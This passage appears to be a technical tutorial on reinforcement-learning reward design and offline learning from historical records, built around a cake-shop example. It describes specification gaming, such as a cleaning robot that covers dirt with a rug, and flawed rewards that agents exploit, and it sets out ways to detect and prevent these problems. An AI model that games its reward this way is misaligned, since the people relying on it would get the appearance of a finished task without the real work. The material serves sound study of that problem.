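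Another approach is to stop training before the true reward starts to fall. Karwowski and colleagues (2023), in *Goodhart's Law in Reinforcement Learning*, derived a stopping rule from a limit on how different the proxy and the true reward could be. The rule prevented the fall in all their tests, but it gave up between 10% and 44% of the reward on average, depending on the environment. Stopping when the results start to look bad would sacrifice less reward, but it is risky because the true reward can drop suddenly, as Pan and colleagues found, and it requires someone to measure the true reward during training.

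A designer can also forbid or penalize known exploits. Osei (2026), in *Specification Gaming and a Constrained Reinforcement Learning Mitigation in a Cleaning Gridworld*, trained a robot on a small grid with four pieces of dirt. The robot was rewarded for cells that didn't look dirty to a sensor, so it could earn reward by carrying dirt to a bin or by covering it with a rug. When trained on this reward alone, it covered two pieces and delivered none to the bin. After penalties were added for covering dirt and for still carrying it at the end, the robot delivered two pieces and covered none.

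In this grid, the sensor's total equals the number of pieces delivered plus the number of penalized acts, so a strict cap on those acts would guarantee a minimum amount of real cleaning for any given total. Osei tested only a fixed penalty, on one layout. The penalized agent also trained for longer and learned partly from demonstrations of honest cleaning, so the penalty may not explain all of the improvement. Osei writes that the final policy abandoned no dirt, but it committed one penalized act and covered nothing, so it must have ended the attempt still carrying a piece.

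The penalty worked on exploits that Osei already knew about. Laidlaw and colleagues observe that with constraints, the difficulty lies in choosing the constraints and their weights instead of designing the reward. The shop's owner can easily ban orders above eight, but only after realizing that an agent rewarded for cakes sold might order 20.

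## Checking and revising a reward function

The owner can check the reward by hand before training an agent that might learn to order 20 cakes. With cakes sold as the reward, a day with 20 cakes and eight customers scores 8, and so does a day with eight cakes and eight customers. The shop loses 40 on the first day and makes 32 on the second, so the reward must be wrong. Knox and colleagues turned calculations of this kind into eight sanity checks, which they tried out on the 19 self-driving papers in their review.

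### The eight checks

1. Look for hints. Find every part of the reward that describes how to act instead of what to achieve. Remove it, or move it into a separate shaping reward of a safe form, such as one based on a potential.
2. Compare two outcomes. Choose a pair that everyone would rank the same way and calculate both returns. The better outcome must have the higher return.
3. Compare a gamble with a safe choice. Work out how much risk the reward allows before doing nothing would score higher, and compare this with the risk that people accept.
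4. Look for loopholes. If a trained agent keeps doing something undesirable, calculate the return for what it did, and again with the undesirable part taken out. If the second return is lower, the reward encourages that behaviour.
5. Look for missing outcomes.
6. Look for outcomes that the reward counts twice.
7. Ask how the designer arrived at the reward. If they kept adjusting it until an agent did well, it may suit only that agent.
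8. Write out the whole problem, including the discount factor, the conditions that end an episode and the length of a time step.

A reward function that fails any of the first four checks has a fault, but failing one of the others is only a reason to examine it more closely.

The thirteen papers that rewarded hints failed the first check, and two more arguably did. Knox and colleagues studied eight of the thirteen in detail and found that none kept its hints separate from its goal. Only one discussed the harm this can do. In that paper, the racing cars failed to take the best line, partly because the reward encouraged them to stay in the centre of the track.

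### Crashing or staying parked

Knox and colleagues imagined comparing a drive that goes well until the car crashes halfway with a car that stays parked. Nobody would choose the crash. Suppose the trip is 10 km long, and the reward gives 1 point per kilometre and subtracts $c$ for a crash. The drive that crashes then returns $5 - c$, while staying parked returns 0. If $c = 3$, the drive that crashes returns 2, so this reward favours crashing over staying parked.

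Knox and colleagues could run this test on nine published rewards, and seven had the same fault of giving the crash a higher return than staying parked. The reward published with CARLA, an open driving simulator, gave 1 point for each metre of progress and subtracted 0.00002 for wrecking the car completely. Knox and colleagues estimate that, on a one-kilometre route, the crash returned 501 and staying parked returned 0.

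In the 10 km example, any penalty above 5 puts the two outcomes in the right order, but the reward may still allow far too much risk. Suppose the car completes its trip with probability $p$ and otherwise crashes halfway. Driving and staying parked are equally good when

$$10p + (1-p)(5-c) = 0, \quad \text{so} \quad p = \frac{c-5}{c+5}$$

With $c = 15$, this gives $p = 0.5$. At that point the car drives one full trip and half of another for every crash, or 15 km. The same calculation gives one crash every $c$ km for any larger penalty, because each kilometre adds 1 to the reward and each crash subtracts $c$.

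The two published rewards that passed the first test did badly on this one, breaking even at a crash every 1.02 km and every 0.11 km. Knox and colleagues compared these figures with a rough estimate of the crash rate for drunk American drivers aged 16 and 17. Under the stricter reward, a car that crashed 2,000 times as often as those drivers would still break even. So none of the nine rewards required safer driving than a drunk teenager's. In the 10 km example, the penalty would have to be around 2,000 points to meet even that standard.

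These estimates depend on assumptions about speeds and route lengths, and one of the nine rewards came from a racing video game, where road safety isn't the aim. The estimates also don't show that the trained cars crashed every kilometre. A crash usually ends the trip, and the agent loses the points it could have earned on the rest of the route, so it will avoid a crash when it can do so easily. The weak penalty matters when the agent has to give up something, such as speed, to be safer.

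A realistic penalty for crashes could stop an agent from learning to drive. An untrained agent crashes so often that staying parked is its best policy, so it may never get the practice it needs to improve. Knox and colleagues suggest starting from a better policy, or adding a temporary reward term that reduces the crash penalty at first and then fades.

The gamble can also expose errors that a comparison of single outcomes misses, such as a charge of 7 per lost customer when the shop's owner would charge 10. A designer could ask the owner to choose between a certain day with eight cakes and six customers, and an order of six cakes with demand left to chance. The certain day loses no customers, so it is worth 12 under either charge. The gamble is worth 12.67 with a charge of 7, but only 10.67 to the owner. The owner would therefore turn it down, which would show that the charge of 7 is too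 low.

### What trial and error does to a reward

Few designers work this way. Booth, Knox and colleagues surveyed 24 reinforcement-learning experts for *The Perils of Trial-and-Error Reward Design* (2023) and found that 92% had used trial and error for their latest reward. They then studied the effects of trial and error in a small grid called Hungry Thirsty, which has food in one corner and water in another. The agent is hungry unless it ate on the previous step, and it can't eat while thirsty. On each step it has a 10% chance of becoming thirsty, and it stays thirsty until it drinks. The task metric is the number of steps, out of 200, on which the agent isn't hungry.

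A reward in this grid consists of four numbers, one for each combination of hungry or not and thirsty or not. Booth and colleagues took nine possible values for each number and discarded the obviously wrong rewards, which left 5,196. They trained Q-learning agents on each reward and ranked the rewards by the task metric, summed over all of training. Then they changed one setting of the algorithm and ranked the rewards again. If some rewards were better than others regardless of that setting, the two rankings would agree.

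They hardly agreed. Booth and colleagues measured agreement with Kendall's tau, which is 1 for identical rankings, −1 for opposite ones and about 0 for unrelated ones.

| Setting changed | From | To | Kendall's tau |
|---|---|---|---|
| Discount factor | 0.99 | 0.8 | 0.07 |
| Discount factor | 0.99 | 0.5 | 0.04 |
| Discount factor | 0.8 | 0.5 | 0.12 |
| Learning rate | 0.25 | 0.05 | 0.11 |

One reward function gave 0.1 when the agent was neither hungry nor thirsty and −1 otherwise. Over 2,000 episodes, its agents averaged about 94,000 steps without hunger with a discount factor of 0.8, but only about 13,000 with 0.99. A designer who had tuned this reward at 0.8 would have overfitted it, making it work well in the setting used for tuning but badly elsewhere. Booth and colleagues also compared four learning algorithms on 107 expert-written rewards and found correlations from −0.08 to 0.25.

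Some of this disagreement has causes other than overfitting. A different discount factor can change which policy is best, as well as how easily the agent learns it, and ten training runs per reward leave some noise in the rankings. But changing the learning rate doesn't change which policy is best, and the rankings agreed no better when the learning rate was varied. For the rewards with the most extreme differences, a thousand further runs confirmed the differences.

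Booth and colleagues then gave 30 people with experience of reinforcement learning an hour to train the best agent they could in the same grid. The participants chose the reward, the algorithm and its settings. Most of the rewards they submitted (83%) led to the right behaviour when the food and water were in neighbouring corners. But 53% of the participants wrote a reward that failed to encode the task, because its best policy was wrong when the food and water were in opposite corners. All the available algorithms could have learned from the plain task metric instead.

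Booth and colleagues looked for overfitting among the 22 participants who had tried several rewards and submitted one that worked at least in the easy layout. They retested all of these participants' rewards with three standard algorithms. Fifteen of the 22 (68%) had discarded a reward that did much better than their final choice with at least one algorithm. One participant had discarded a reward that scored 138,092 with a common algorithm and submitted one that scored 1,031. This definition of overfitting is generous, because participants could win a bonus for the performance of a single agent and so had good reason to choose a reward that suited their own algorithm. Still, published comparisons of algorithms often use one reward for all of them, and if its designer tuned it on one algorithm, the others are at a disadvantage.

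### Scoring states and forgetting the sum

The wrong rewards had a common cause. Most participants (83%) scored each situation by how good they thought it was. One ranked the situations from best to worst, giving 1 to being neither hungry nor thirsty, 0.3 to being only hungry, −0.35 to being only thirsty, and −1 to being both. The best policy under this reward is to stand at the water and drink forever, although each number sounds sensible.

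The agent's total reward also depends on how long each situation lasts. At the water, the agent can keep collecting 0.3 for being hungry but not thirsty. If the food is nine steps away, the agent has a 61% chance of becoming thirsty before it gets there, and then it loses 1 on every step back to the water. Only 30% of participants mentioned that rewards accumulate or that it matters how often the agent visits each situation.

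The shop's owner could easily make the same mistake by giving a good day 1 point, an average day 0.3 and a bad day −1. To check these numbers, the owner would have to add them up over the days that follow from each order. In the grid, adding up the points for a few typical journeys would have exposed the problem.

Hungry Thirsty is one small grid with an exactly known task metric, whereas real designers often have trouble saying what they want. Most participants were students, and they had one hour. The exact percentages may therefore not carry over to professional teams with months to work. But a professional team's problem will usually have many more outcomes and more room for the same mistake.

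### Measuring how far two rewards agree

Training an agent to test every version of a reward is slow, so researchers have looked for ways to compare rewards directly. Comparing the numbers themselves doesn't work, because doubling a reward or adding potential-based shaping changes its numbers but not the best policy. Gleave, Dennis and colleagues (2020), in *Quantifying Differences in Reward Functions*, introduced a distance called EPIC (equivalent-policy invariant comparison), which ignores such changes. It first converts each reward to a standard form:

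$$C(R)(s,a,s') = R(s,a,s') + \mathbb{E}\big[\gamma R(s',A,S') - R(s,A,S') - \gamma R(S,A,S')\big]$$

The capital letters in brackets stand for states and actions drawn at random, and $\mathbb{E}$ is the average over these draws. If a designer has added $\gamma\Phi(s') - \Phi(s)$ to the reward, the terms in brackets take it away again. The second stage calculates the correlation $\rho$ (rho) between the two standardized rewards over a chosen set of situations and actions:

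$$D_{\text{EPIC}} = \sqrt{\frac{1-\rho}{2}}$$

Scaling a reward up or shifting it doesn't affect a correlation, so equivalent rewards have a distance of 0. Exact opposites have a distance of 1.

Gleave and colleagues proved that the distance limits how much worse a policy trained on one reward can be when judged by the other. In their experiments, the distance also predicted how well policies trained on learned rewards would do, even in new environments. But that limit can be very loose. *STARC* (2023) proves that, for any distance of this type, a small value does not guarantee a small loss relative to the range of returns that policies can achieve. *Dynamics-Aware Comparison of Learned Reward Functions* (2022) points out that the standard form tests a learned reward on situations outside its training data, where its values may be meaningless.

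EPIC also needs a correct reward to compare with, which the designer of a new reward doesn't have. It is more useful for comparing two versions of a reward, for instance to confirm that a colleague's rewrite has changed only the hints.

Muslimani, Johnstonbaugh and colleagues (2025), in *Towards Improving Reward Design in RL*, use a person's rankings instead of a correct reward. Their trajectory alignment coefficient compares how the person and the reward rank the same pairs of outcomes:

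$$\sigma_{\text{TAC}} = \frac{P - Q}{\sqrt{(P+Q+X_0)(P+Q+Y_0)}}$$

$P$ is the number of pairs on which the two rankings agree, and $Q$ is the number on which they disagree. $X_0$ is the number of pairs tied only under the reward function, and $Y_0$ is the number tied only in the person's ranking. The result is 1 for perfect agreement and −1 for complete disagreement. Like EPIC, it doesn't change with scaling or potential-based shaping, provided the outcomes in each pair have the same starting conditions.

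In the driving example, a successful trip returns 10, staying parked 0 and a crash −50. A car that succeeds nine times in ten and otherwise crashes has an expected return of 4, so the reward ranks it above a parked car. Most people would rather leave such a car parked. These four options form six pairs, and the reward agrees with people's preferences on the other five, so the coefficient is (5 − 1) / 6, or about 0.67.

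The next table uses the shop example to show what these measures can miss. It compares three possible rewards with the owner's true score, which subtracts 10 for each lost customer. The EPIC distance and the first coefficient use the nine kinds of day, weighted equally. The second coefficient compares only the three orders, treating each as a gamble over demand.

| Charge in the reward | Order the agent learns | EPIC distance | Coefficient for nine days | Coefficient for three orders |
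|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 6 | 0.48 | 0.51 | −0.33 |
| 7 | 6 | 0.10 | 0.99 | 0.33 |
| 16 | 8 | 0.12 | 0.91 | 1 |

A charge of 7 is closer to the owner's score than a charge of 16 by both measures on the nine days, yet it teaches the agent the wrong order. The mistake costs only 1.33 a day, so the small distance reflects the damage fairly well. Only the coefficient for the three orders identifies the right reward. A designer who uses the coefficient should therefore ask people to rank some gambles or whole policies, not only single outcomes.

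### Do the scores help designers?

Muslimani and colleagues tested the coefficient on 11 practitioners, who had to choose the better of two rewards for Hungry Thirsty. A choice counted as correct if agents trained on the chosen reward did better. The practitioners were right 65% of the time when they saw only the rewards, 93% when they also saw the coefficient, and 95% when a chart of the rankings accompanied it. With the coefficient, they also reported a much lower mental workload and took about half as long, but the differences in time weren't statistically significant, and the time excluded ranking the 12 example outcomes. That ranking came from the task metric itself, so it had none of the mistakes a real expert would make.

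Choosing between two finished rewards is easier than writing one. In a follow-up, *The Trajectory Alignment Coefficient in Two Acts*, Muslimani, Du and colleagues (2026) asked 11 practitioners to set the eight weights in the reward for Lunar Lander, a game in which a spacecraft must land between two flags. For each pair of landings, all 11 could see whether their weights gave a higher return to the one an expert preferred, but only six also saw the coefficient. Agents trained on those six people's rewards landed on the pad 63% of the time, compared with 20% for the other five. With groups this small, both averages are very uncertain, and the difference only just reached significance. By comparison, the game's standard reward produced a successful landing every time.

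The work was also tedious, as people changed their weights about 44 times with the coefficient and 50 times without it. Muslimani and colleagues therefore had a program learn the weights from the expert's 148 comparisons, using a smooth version of the coefficient. If $G_1$ and $G_2$ are the returns of the preferred and the rejected landing, each comparison contributes $\tanh(\alpha(G_1 - G_2))$ to the score, where $\alpha$ sets how sharply the score responds to the difference. The learned weights led to 70% successful landings, about as good as the weights chosen by people who had seen the coefficient.

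In the smooth version, a comparison's influence on the weights fades once the model is badly wrong about it, whereas in the usual training method for reward models, its influence stays strong. In the racing game Gran Turismo 7, this led to a much larger weight on progress (7.0 instead of 0.5) and an average lap time of 271 seconds instead of 278. Reducing the influence of these comparisons helps when they are human mistakes, but it could do harm when they reflect real preferences that the reward's list of outcomes leaves out.

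### What to change after watching an agent

In the lecture slides *How to Specify Aligned Reinforcement Learning Problems*, Knox writes that the field has no best practices for designing rewards yet, and sketches a possible procedure. The designer picks the fewest outcomes that distinguish success from failure and combines them in a weighted sum. The designer then adjusts the weights until the sum ranks outcomes and gambles as the designer would, rather than choosing the weights that make the agent learn fastest. Finally, the designer evaluates the reward function and may return to an earlier step.

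Watching the agent can still reveal mistakes in the reward function. If the shop's owner sees regular customers leave angry on busy days and realizes that losing them matters more than expected, the owner should raise the charge. The owner may also add an outcome nobody had thought of, or close a loophole. But if the agent is learning slowly, the owner shouldn't lower the charge from 10 to 7 to improve the learning curve, because the customers are still worth the same.

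Designers should keep the settings that help an algorithm learn separate from those that define the problem. Booth and colleagues recommend writing two reward functions, one that states the problem and one that makes learning easier, which the designer can tune freely. Knox recommends the same for the discount factor. In driving, where a time step often lasts a tenth of a second, a discount factor of 0.99 reduces a reward to a tenth of its value after 23 seconds and a hundredth after 46. An engineer may need such a factor for stable training, but using it to evaluate the finished policy would give almost no weight to a crash a minute into the drive.

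A designer who has one reward with hints and one without can plot both returns during training. If the return with hints rises while the return without them stalls or falls, the hints are rewarding the wrong behavior. The designer should also check whether the software changes the reward. Some programs clip large values, so a penalty of a million for a crash can end up no larger than the reward of 1 for arriving.

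Returns from before and after a change to the reward function aren't comparable, so the owner needs to judge every version by the same task metric. The grid experiments also suggest repeating the final test with a second algorithm and in the hardest conditions the agent will face, since many of the faulty rewards worked well when the food and water were close together.

The main task metric belongs in the reward if the agent can learn from it. Other figures are worth recording but not rewarding. Some only describe a way of reaching the goal, such as keeping to the middle of the lane. Others, such as leftover cakes, would count a cost twice. A third group is useful as a warning only as long as nobody tries to improve it. For example, California requires companies to report how far their self-driving cars travel between disengagements, which occur when the automatic mode switches off or a safety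 driver takes over. Knox and colleagues note that these interventions often prevent collisions. If safety drivers stepped in less readily, the cars would go further between disengagements but might also crash more often.

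## Learning from historical records without acting

Even with a well-checked reward, an agent needs experience to learn from. The cake shop's owner doesn't want to try out orders on real customers, but has years of past orders on file. With offline reinforcement learning, the agent can learn from that file without placing any orders, but it can't test its guesses.

### What a usable record contains

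Levine and colleagues define the data as a list of transitions, each with a state, an action, a reward and the next state. A shop should keep rather more than that:

| Field | Example from one day |
|---|---|
| State when ordering | Tuesday, full custom, dry weather forecast |
| Action | 6 cakes |
| Probability of that action | 0.8 |
| Actions available | 4, 6 or 8 cakes |
| Metrics | Profit 24, customers turned away 2, cakes left over 0 |
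| Next state | Wednesday, thin custom |

The state should hold only what the owner knew when placing the order. The probability is how likely the behaviour policy, meaning the people or system whose past decisions produced the records, was to make the recorded choice. Software that chooses partly at random can log this probability exactly, but for a human shopkeeper, someone has to estimate it from how often the shopkeeper made each choice in similar situations. Rawat points out that it corresponds to the propensity in causal inference, and it is useful later for estimating how well a new policy would do.

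The list of available actions matters because Q-learning uses the value of the best action available in the next state. If the supplier had only six cakes on Wednesday, the value of ordering eight shouldn't count. Recording metrics separately, as in Facebook's records, lets designers choose the weights later. A record should also show why an episode ended, since the file stops whether the robot fell over or ran out of time.

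### Why Q-learning goes wrong on fixed records

Q-learning can learn from decisions that somebody else made, so the obvious approach is to run it on the file. Suppose the owner ordered four cakes on half the days and six on the other half. The average profits were 16 and 17.33. To guess the profit from other orders, the agent draws a straight line through these two points. (A neural network would draw a more complicated curve, but it would also have to guess.)

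| Order | Days in the records | Predicted profit | True expected profit |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | Half | 16 | 16 |
| 6 | Half | 17.33 | 17.33 |
| 8 | None | 18.67 | 12 |
| 20 | None | 26.67 | −60 |

The agent picks 20. Researchers call this extrapolation error. An agent learning live would make the same mistake once, lose at least 40, and lower its estimate. An agent learning from fixed records never sees the result of picking 20, so it can't correct its estimate. Another thousand days of fours and sixes would make the line more precise but would not fix the error.

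The error also spreads to orders that the records cover well. With a discount factor of 0.9, the agent values each order at today's profit plus 0.9 times its highest estimated value for tomorrow. If it estimates that ordering 20 earns 26.67 every day, that highest value settles at about 267, and its estimate for ordering six today is about 257. The correct value for six is 173, and the correct value of ordering 20 every day is −600.

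Levine and colleagues attribute the difficulty to the goal of outperforming the behaviour policy. To do so, the agent has to act differently, so it must predict what would happen if it did. But machine learning is most reliable on cases that resemble its training data. Choosing the action with the highest estimate makes this worse, because the search favours actions whose estimates are too high. The remedies all restrict this search in some way.

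### Copying past decisions

Imitation avoids the search. Behaviour cloning, its simplest form, trains a policy to predict the action the behaviour policy took in each state. It needs no reward and estimates no values. In the shop, the cloned policy would order four and six equally often and earn 16.67 a day, which is 0.67 less than always ordering six.

Small copying errors can add up over a long task. Levine and colleagues show that a policy that errs at a rate $\varepsilon$ in situations like the recorded ones makes at most $H^2\varepsilon$ mistakes in a task of $H$ steps, leaving out a constant, and that no better limit is possible. At an error rate of 1% over 100 steps, the limit is 100 mistakes, or one at every step. A single mistake can take the policy into a situation that isn't in the records, where the 1% rate no longer applies, and it may keep making mistakes until the end. The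 limit would fall to $H\varepsilon$, or one mistake in this example, if an expert could label the situations that the new policy itself gets into, but this requires letting the policy act.

Imitation also goes wrong when people solve a problem in several ways. If half of the recorded drivers passed a pothole on the left and half on the right, a policy that learns the average will drive into it. Diffusion and consistency models don't have this problem because they can represent several distinct choices at once. *Reinforcement Learning: From Algorithms To Foundation Models* reports that imitation with these models did about as well as many popular offline reinforcement-learning methods on standard benchmarks.

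That makes imitation a demanding baseline, and a project gains nothing from value estimates that can't beat it. There is most reason to go beyond imitation when the records are plentiful but mediocre. *When Life Gives You BC, Make Q-functions* (2026) notes that robotics datasets often don't fit that description, because successful demonstrations are fairly easy to collect. Offline reinforcement learning can also combine parts of different records. In an example from Levine and colleagues, a robot that has cooked one soup with onions and meat and another with carrots and cucumbers might learn to make one with onions and carrots.

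### Staying close to the behaviour policy

Batch-constrained Q-learning (BCQ) first learns which actions the behaviour policy tended to take, then picks the one with the highest value among those. For a short list of actions, a typical rule excludes any action less than 30% as likely as the most common one. In the shop, this rules out ordering eight or 20, and the agent orders six.

The rule filters actions by how common they were, regardless of how much evidence there is about them. If the owner had ordered eight on 5% of days for ten years, there would be about 180 days of evidence, which is plenty, but BCQ with this setting would still exclude ordering eight.

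TD3+BC, which Scott Fujimoto and Shixiang Gu published in 2021, adds a charge for departing from the recorded action. The policy $\pi$ maximizes

$$\lambda\, Q(s,\pi(s)) - \big(\pi(s)-a\big)^2$$

averaged over the records, where $a$ is the action on file and $\lambda$ (lambda) is the weight on the estimated value. If the shop could order any number of cakes, and the agent still used the straight line as its estimate of value, the best order under this formula would be $5 + \lambda/3$. With $\lambda = 3$ it orders six, with $\lambda = 9$ it orders eight, and with $\lambda = 45$ it is back at 20. So the method only works if somebody picks a sensible weight, and the records alone don't reveal which weight that is.

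### Lowering the value of unfamiliar actions

Pessimism means valuing actions that the records hardly contain at less than their estimated worth. Conservative Q-learning, or CQL, builds this into the training of the value estimates. It minimizes

$$\alpha\,\mathbb{E}_{s}\Big[\log\sum_{a} e^{Q(s,a)} - \mathbb{E}_{a\sim D}\,Q(s,a)\Big] + \tfrac{1}{2}\,\mathbb{E}_{D}\big[(Q(s,a)-y)^2\big]$$

where $D$ stands for the records. The last term is ordinary Q-learning, which moves each estimate towards its target $y$, the reward plus the discounted value of the next state. The term multiplied by $\alpha$ (alpha) is the penalty. Its first part is a smoothed version of the highest value in the state, so training pushes down whichever actions look best. Its second part pushes the recorded actions back up.

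If the estimates start at the straight-line predictions, more than 99.9% of the downward push falls on the estimate for ordering 20. As that estimate drops, the push moves to the estimate for ordering 8. If each order size has its own entry in a table, the estimates for 20 and 8 both fall far below the others, and 6 ends up with a higher estimate than 4.

The penalty can also lower the estimate for a good action too much. Suppose the owner ordered four on nine days out of ten and six on the tenth. With $\alpha = 1$, the estimates settle at about 16.2 for four and 15.4 for six, so the agent orders four. With $\alpha = 0.1$, it orders six. More data in the same proportions wouldn't change either choice, because the penalty depends on an action's share of the records, not the number of days. Other pessimistic methods subtract an amount that shrinks as an action appears more times in the records,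 so with enough data the agent would eventually order six.

### Learning only from recorded actions

Implicit Q-learning, or IQL, never asks what an unrecorded action is worth. *Offline RL for Adaptive Policy Retrieval in Prior Authorization* (2026), which trains agents with both methods, describes this as a different philosophy from CQL's penalty. IQL learns a separate value $V(s)$ for each state by minimizing

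$$\mathbb{E}_{D}\Big[\,\big|\tau - \mathbf{1}(u<0)\big|\;u^2\Big], \qquad u = Q(s,a) - V(s)$$

The bracketed weight is $\tau$ (tau) when a recorded action is worth more than $V(s)$, and $1-\tau$ when it is worth less. At $\tau = 0.5$ the two weights are equal, and in the shop $V$ is the average, 16.67. At $\tau = 0.9$, underestimating the better action counts nine times as much as overestimating the worse one, and $V$ rises to 17.2. As $\tau$ approaches 1, $V$ approaches 17.33, the value of the best recorded order. The agent uses $V$ instead of the maximum to estimate the next state's value, so the fictional profit from 20 cakes never enters the calculation.

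IQL trains its policy to imitate the records, giving more weight to better actions, in proportion to $e^{\beta(Q(s,a)-V(s))}$. If fours and sixes are equally common in the file, the policy chooses six on 60% of days with $\beta = 0.3$ and on 98% with $\beta = 3$. It can't learn to choose eight, even if eight is better, because the file contains no eights to imitate.

### What the records must cover

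An unrestricted search needs records of everything it might choose. Careful methods need less. *Survival Instinct in Offline Reinforcement Learning* (Li, Misra and colleagues, 2023) states a common condition:

$$\max_{s,a}\;\frac{d^{\pi^*}(s,a)}{\mu(s,a)} < \infty$$

Here $d^{\pi^*}(s,a)$ is how often the best policy would be in state $s$ and take action $a$, and $\mu(s,a)$ is how often that pair occurs in the records. The records must include every state the best policy would reach, paired with the actions it would take there, but they needn't include actions it would avoid.

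If the reward is today's profit, the file of fours and sixes meets this condition. The best order is six, which makes up half the file, so the ratio is 2. If the reward also subtracts 10 for each customer turned away, the best order is eight, which never appears in the file, so the ratio is infinite. A careful method will then choose six, which scores 10.67, while eight would score 12.

| Method | Treatment of actions missing from the records | What the records must contain |
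|---|---|---|
| Imitation | Doesn't learn to take them | Decisions good enough to copy |
| BCQ | Leaves them off the menu | Better actions that were fairly common |
| TD3+BC | Charges for distance from the recorded action | Better actions close to the recorded ones |
| CQL | Lowers their values | The steps of a good policy, often enough to survive the penalty |
| IQL | Never values them | The steps of a good policy, not necessarily in one record |

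In the sequential shop, it matters which situations the file covers, as well as which orders. Years of ordering four or six would have kept driving customers away, so the file might contain very few days when the shop had all its customers, and little evidence about how to keep them.

### Hidden reasons for past decisions

Records can cover every action thoroughly and still mislead the agent. Suppose the owner had a very good source of information about local events and always ordered exactly one cake per customer. The records would contain the orders and profits but not what the owner knew about the events.

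| Order | Average profit in the records | Expected profit if ordered every day |
|---|---|---|
| 4 | 16 | 16 |
| 6 | 24 | 17.33 |
| 8 | 32 | 12 |

An agent that learns from this file will order eight every day and earn 12, while the owner earned 24. Something that isn't in the records influenced both the order and the profit, a problem known as confounding. None of the remedies helps, because each order makes up a third of the file and the agent has no reason to be cautious about eight. Even imitating the owner fails, because without the owner's information the agent can only order four, six and eight at random, which earns 15.11.

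Medical records have the same problem. If doctors give the strongest drug to the patients who look sickest but don't record how sick they looked, the drug will appear to do harm.

Rawat explains that economists treat this as the defining problem of working with data, whereas reinforcement-learning researchers have mostly generated their data in simulators they controlled. To infer from the records what an action causes, the analyst has to assume that they include everything that influenced both the decision and the outcome. The owner can make that assumption more plausible by recording the information behind each order. Choosing some orders at random is more reliable, because random choices can't depend on what the owner knows. Accidents can serve the same purpose. If the supplier sometimes sends only four cakes for reasons unrelated to demand, the owner can use those days to estimate fairly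 what four cakes earn.

### Comparing the methods

Published comparisons don't settle which method is best, partly because many of them rely on live testing. In *A Clean Slate for Offline Reinforcement Learning*, Jackson, Berdica and colleagues (2025) criticize earlier researchers for tuning settings with extensive live trials that their papers didn't document. An owner who chose $\lambda$ or $\alpha$ this way would be running the experiments that the records were meant to replace. A rough comparison of two orders takes about 50 days, so testing even four candidate settings could take months.

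The number of policies users can test live before choosing one can change which algorithm is preferable. *Showing Your Offline Reinforcement Learning Work* (2021) reanalysed published scores for the algorithms CRR and BREMEN and found that the preferred one changed once users could test eight policies. For imitation with diffusion and consistency models, *Reinforcement Learning: From Algorithms To Foundation Models* gives two scores each, one for the model selected from the records alone and one for the best model found in live tests. The second score is the most the method could achieve, and a business would usually get less.

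Jackson and colleagues propose a protocol that counts live trials. They also rewrote many methods in a common form and combined their parts into two new ones, TD3-AWR and MoBRAC, which they report substantially outperformed established baselines. These are benchmark results reported by the methods' own developers, but the common code removes at least one source of unfairness from the comparison.

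Newer papers still have to combine results from different sources to compare algorithms. *Peng's Q(λ) for Conservative Value Estimation in Offline Reinforcement Learning* (2026) compares imitation, TD3+BC, CQL, IQL and four successors of CQL after a million training steps each. It takes many baseline scores from earlier papers and reruns methods where scores are missing. Differences in code and tuning can then look like differences between algorithms.

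The shop could sensibly start with imitation and one careful method, with the settings fixed in advance. If the careful method wins only after several rounds of live tuning, those rounds should count against it in the comparison.

### What happens to a wrong reward

All of this assumes that the rewards in the records are correct. Li and colleagues tested what happens when they aren't. They replaced the reward at every step in benchmark records with zero, a random number between 0 and 1, or the negative of the true reward. They then trained five algorithms on each version and judged every policy by the true reward. The algorithms were CQL and IQL; ATAC and PSPI, which have proven forms of pessimism; and the decision transformer, which predicts which action would lead to a requested return. In total, they trained about 16,000 agents.

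The table gives ATAC's scores on simulated robots that have to run or hop forwards. A score of 0 is about what random actions achieve, and 100 is expert level.

| Robot and source of the records | Past policy | Imitation | True reward | Zero | Random | Negative |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hopper, half-trained agent | 44.3 | 53.3 | 84.8 | 94.0 | 92.3 | 91.5 |
| Walker, half-trained agent | 62.0 | 68.1 | 86.8 | 76.6 | 76.8 | 72.7 |
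| Hopper, many stages of training | 15.0 | 26.7 | 101.5 | 65.7 | 77.2 | 48.1 |
| Cheetah, half-trained and expert agents | 64.4 | 67.9 | 91.5 | 46.4 | 44.9 | 41.0 |

In the first row, every false reward produced a better hopper than the true reward. This is very odd, because the true reward is given for staying upright and moving forwards. An agent that learned by interaction from the negative of that reward would score well by falling over immediately.

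Li and colleagues attribute this to pessimism combined with how the records were produced. An attempt ends when the hopper falls, so the longest records are mostly the best ones. A pessimistic agent assigns a very low value to anything the records don't show, including whatever comes after a record ends. In these experiments, ATAC's value estimates could become twice as negative as the total from receiving the worst reward forever. The agent therefore assigned a higher value to staying upright than to falling, even when every upright step had a negative reward.

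They call this a survival instinct, and prove that a sufficiently pessimistic algorithm approximately solves a constrained problem:

$$\max_\pi V_{\tilde r}(\pi) \quad \text{subject to} \quad \pi \text{ staying within the records}$$

where $\tilde r$ is the reward on file, right or wrong. Nobody wrote this limit down, but it works like the shop's limit on lost customers. If every policy that stays within the records is good, the reward hardly matters. Li and colleagues show this in a small grid with a key to reach and lava to avoid. The recorded attempts stopped when they touched lava, while an agent that reached the key could stay there for ever. A pessimistic agent found the key with all three false rewards, and plain imitation failed.

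The cheetah's attempts always last 1,000 steps, however badly it runs, so an agent can stay within the records and still run poorly. On these records, the algorithms mostly did no better than imitation when given false rewards, and ATAC did much worse on the mixed file in the last row. The hopper's records from many stages of training show several ways to stay upright, some much faster than others, and the agent again needed the true reward to choose well among them. Wider coverage lets an agent learn a better policy from a correct reward, but also a worse one from a wrong reward.

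Two choices in the experiments make the results look more general than they are. Li and colleagues used the true score to select each algorithm's degree of pessimism separately for every dataset and false reward. With at most four settings to choose from, this can't explain the whole effect, but an owner without the true reward couldn't do the same. They also edited the records with false rewards, deleting the moments when a robot fell. These deletions, more than sensitivity to the reward, explain why CQL scored only 2.0 on the half-trained walker with a zero reward, since it scored 2.1 with the true reward and the same deletions.

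The study also covered 15 tasks with a robot arm. Imitation succeeded 58% of the time at inserting a peg, while ATAC with the negative reward succeeded 92% of the time. For these tasks, Li and colleagues had changed the benchmark so that success ended an attempt and counted as a state the agent could stay in forever. They say the original data, in which all attempts have the same length, would generally not have this advantage. Pessimism wasn't always useful on these tasks either. Imitation succeeded 72% of the time at picking an object out of a bin, while ATAC with the true reward succeeded 41% of the time.

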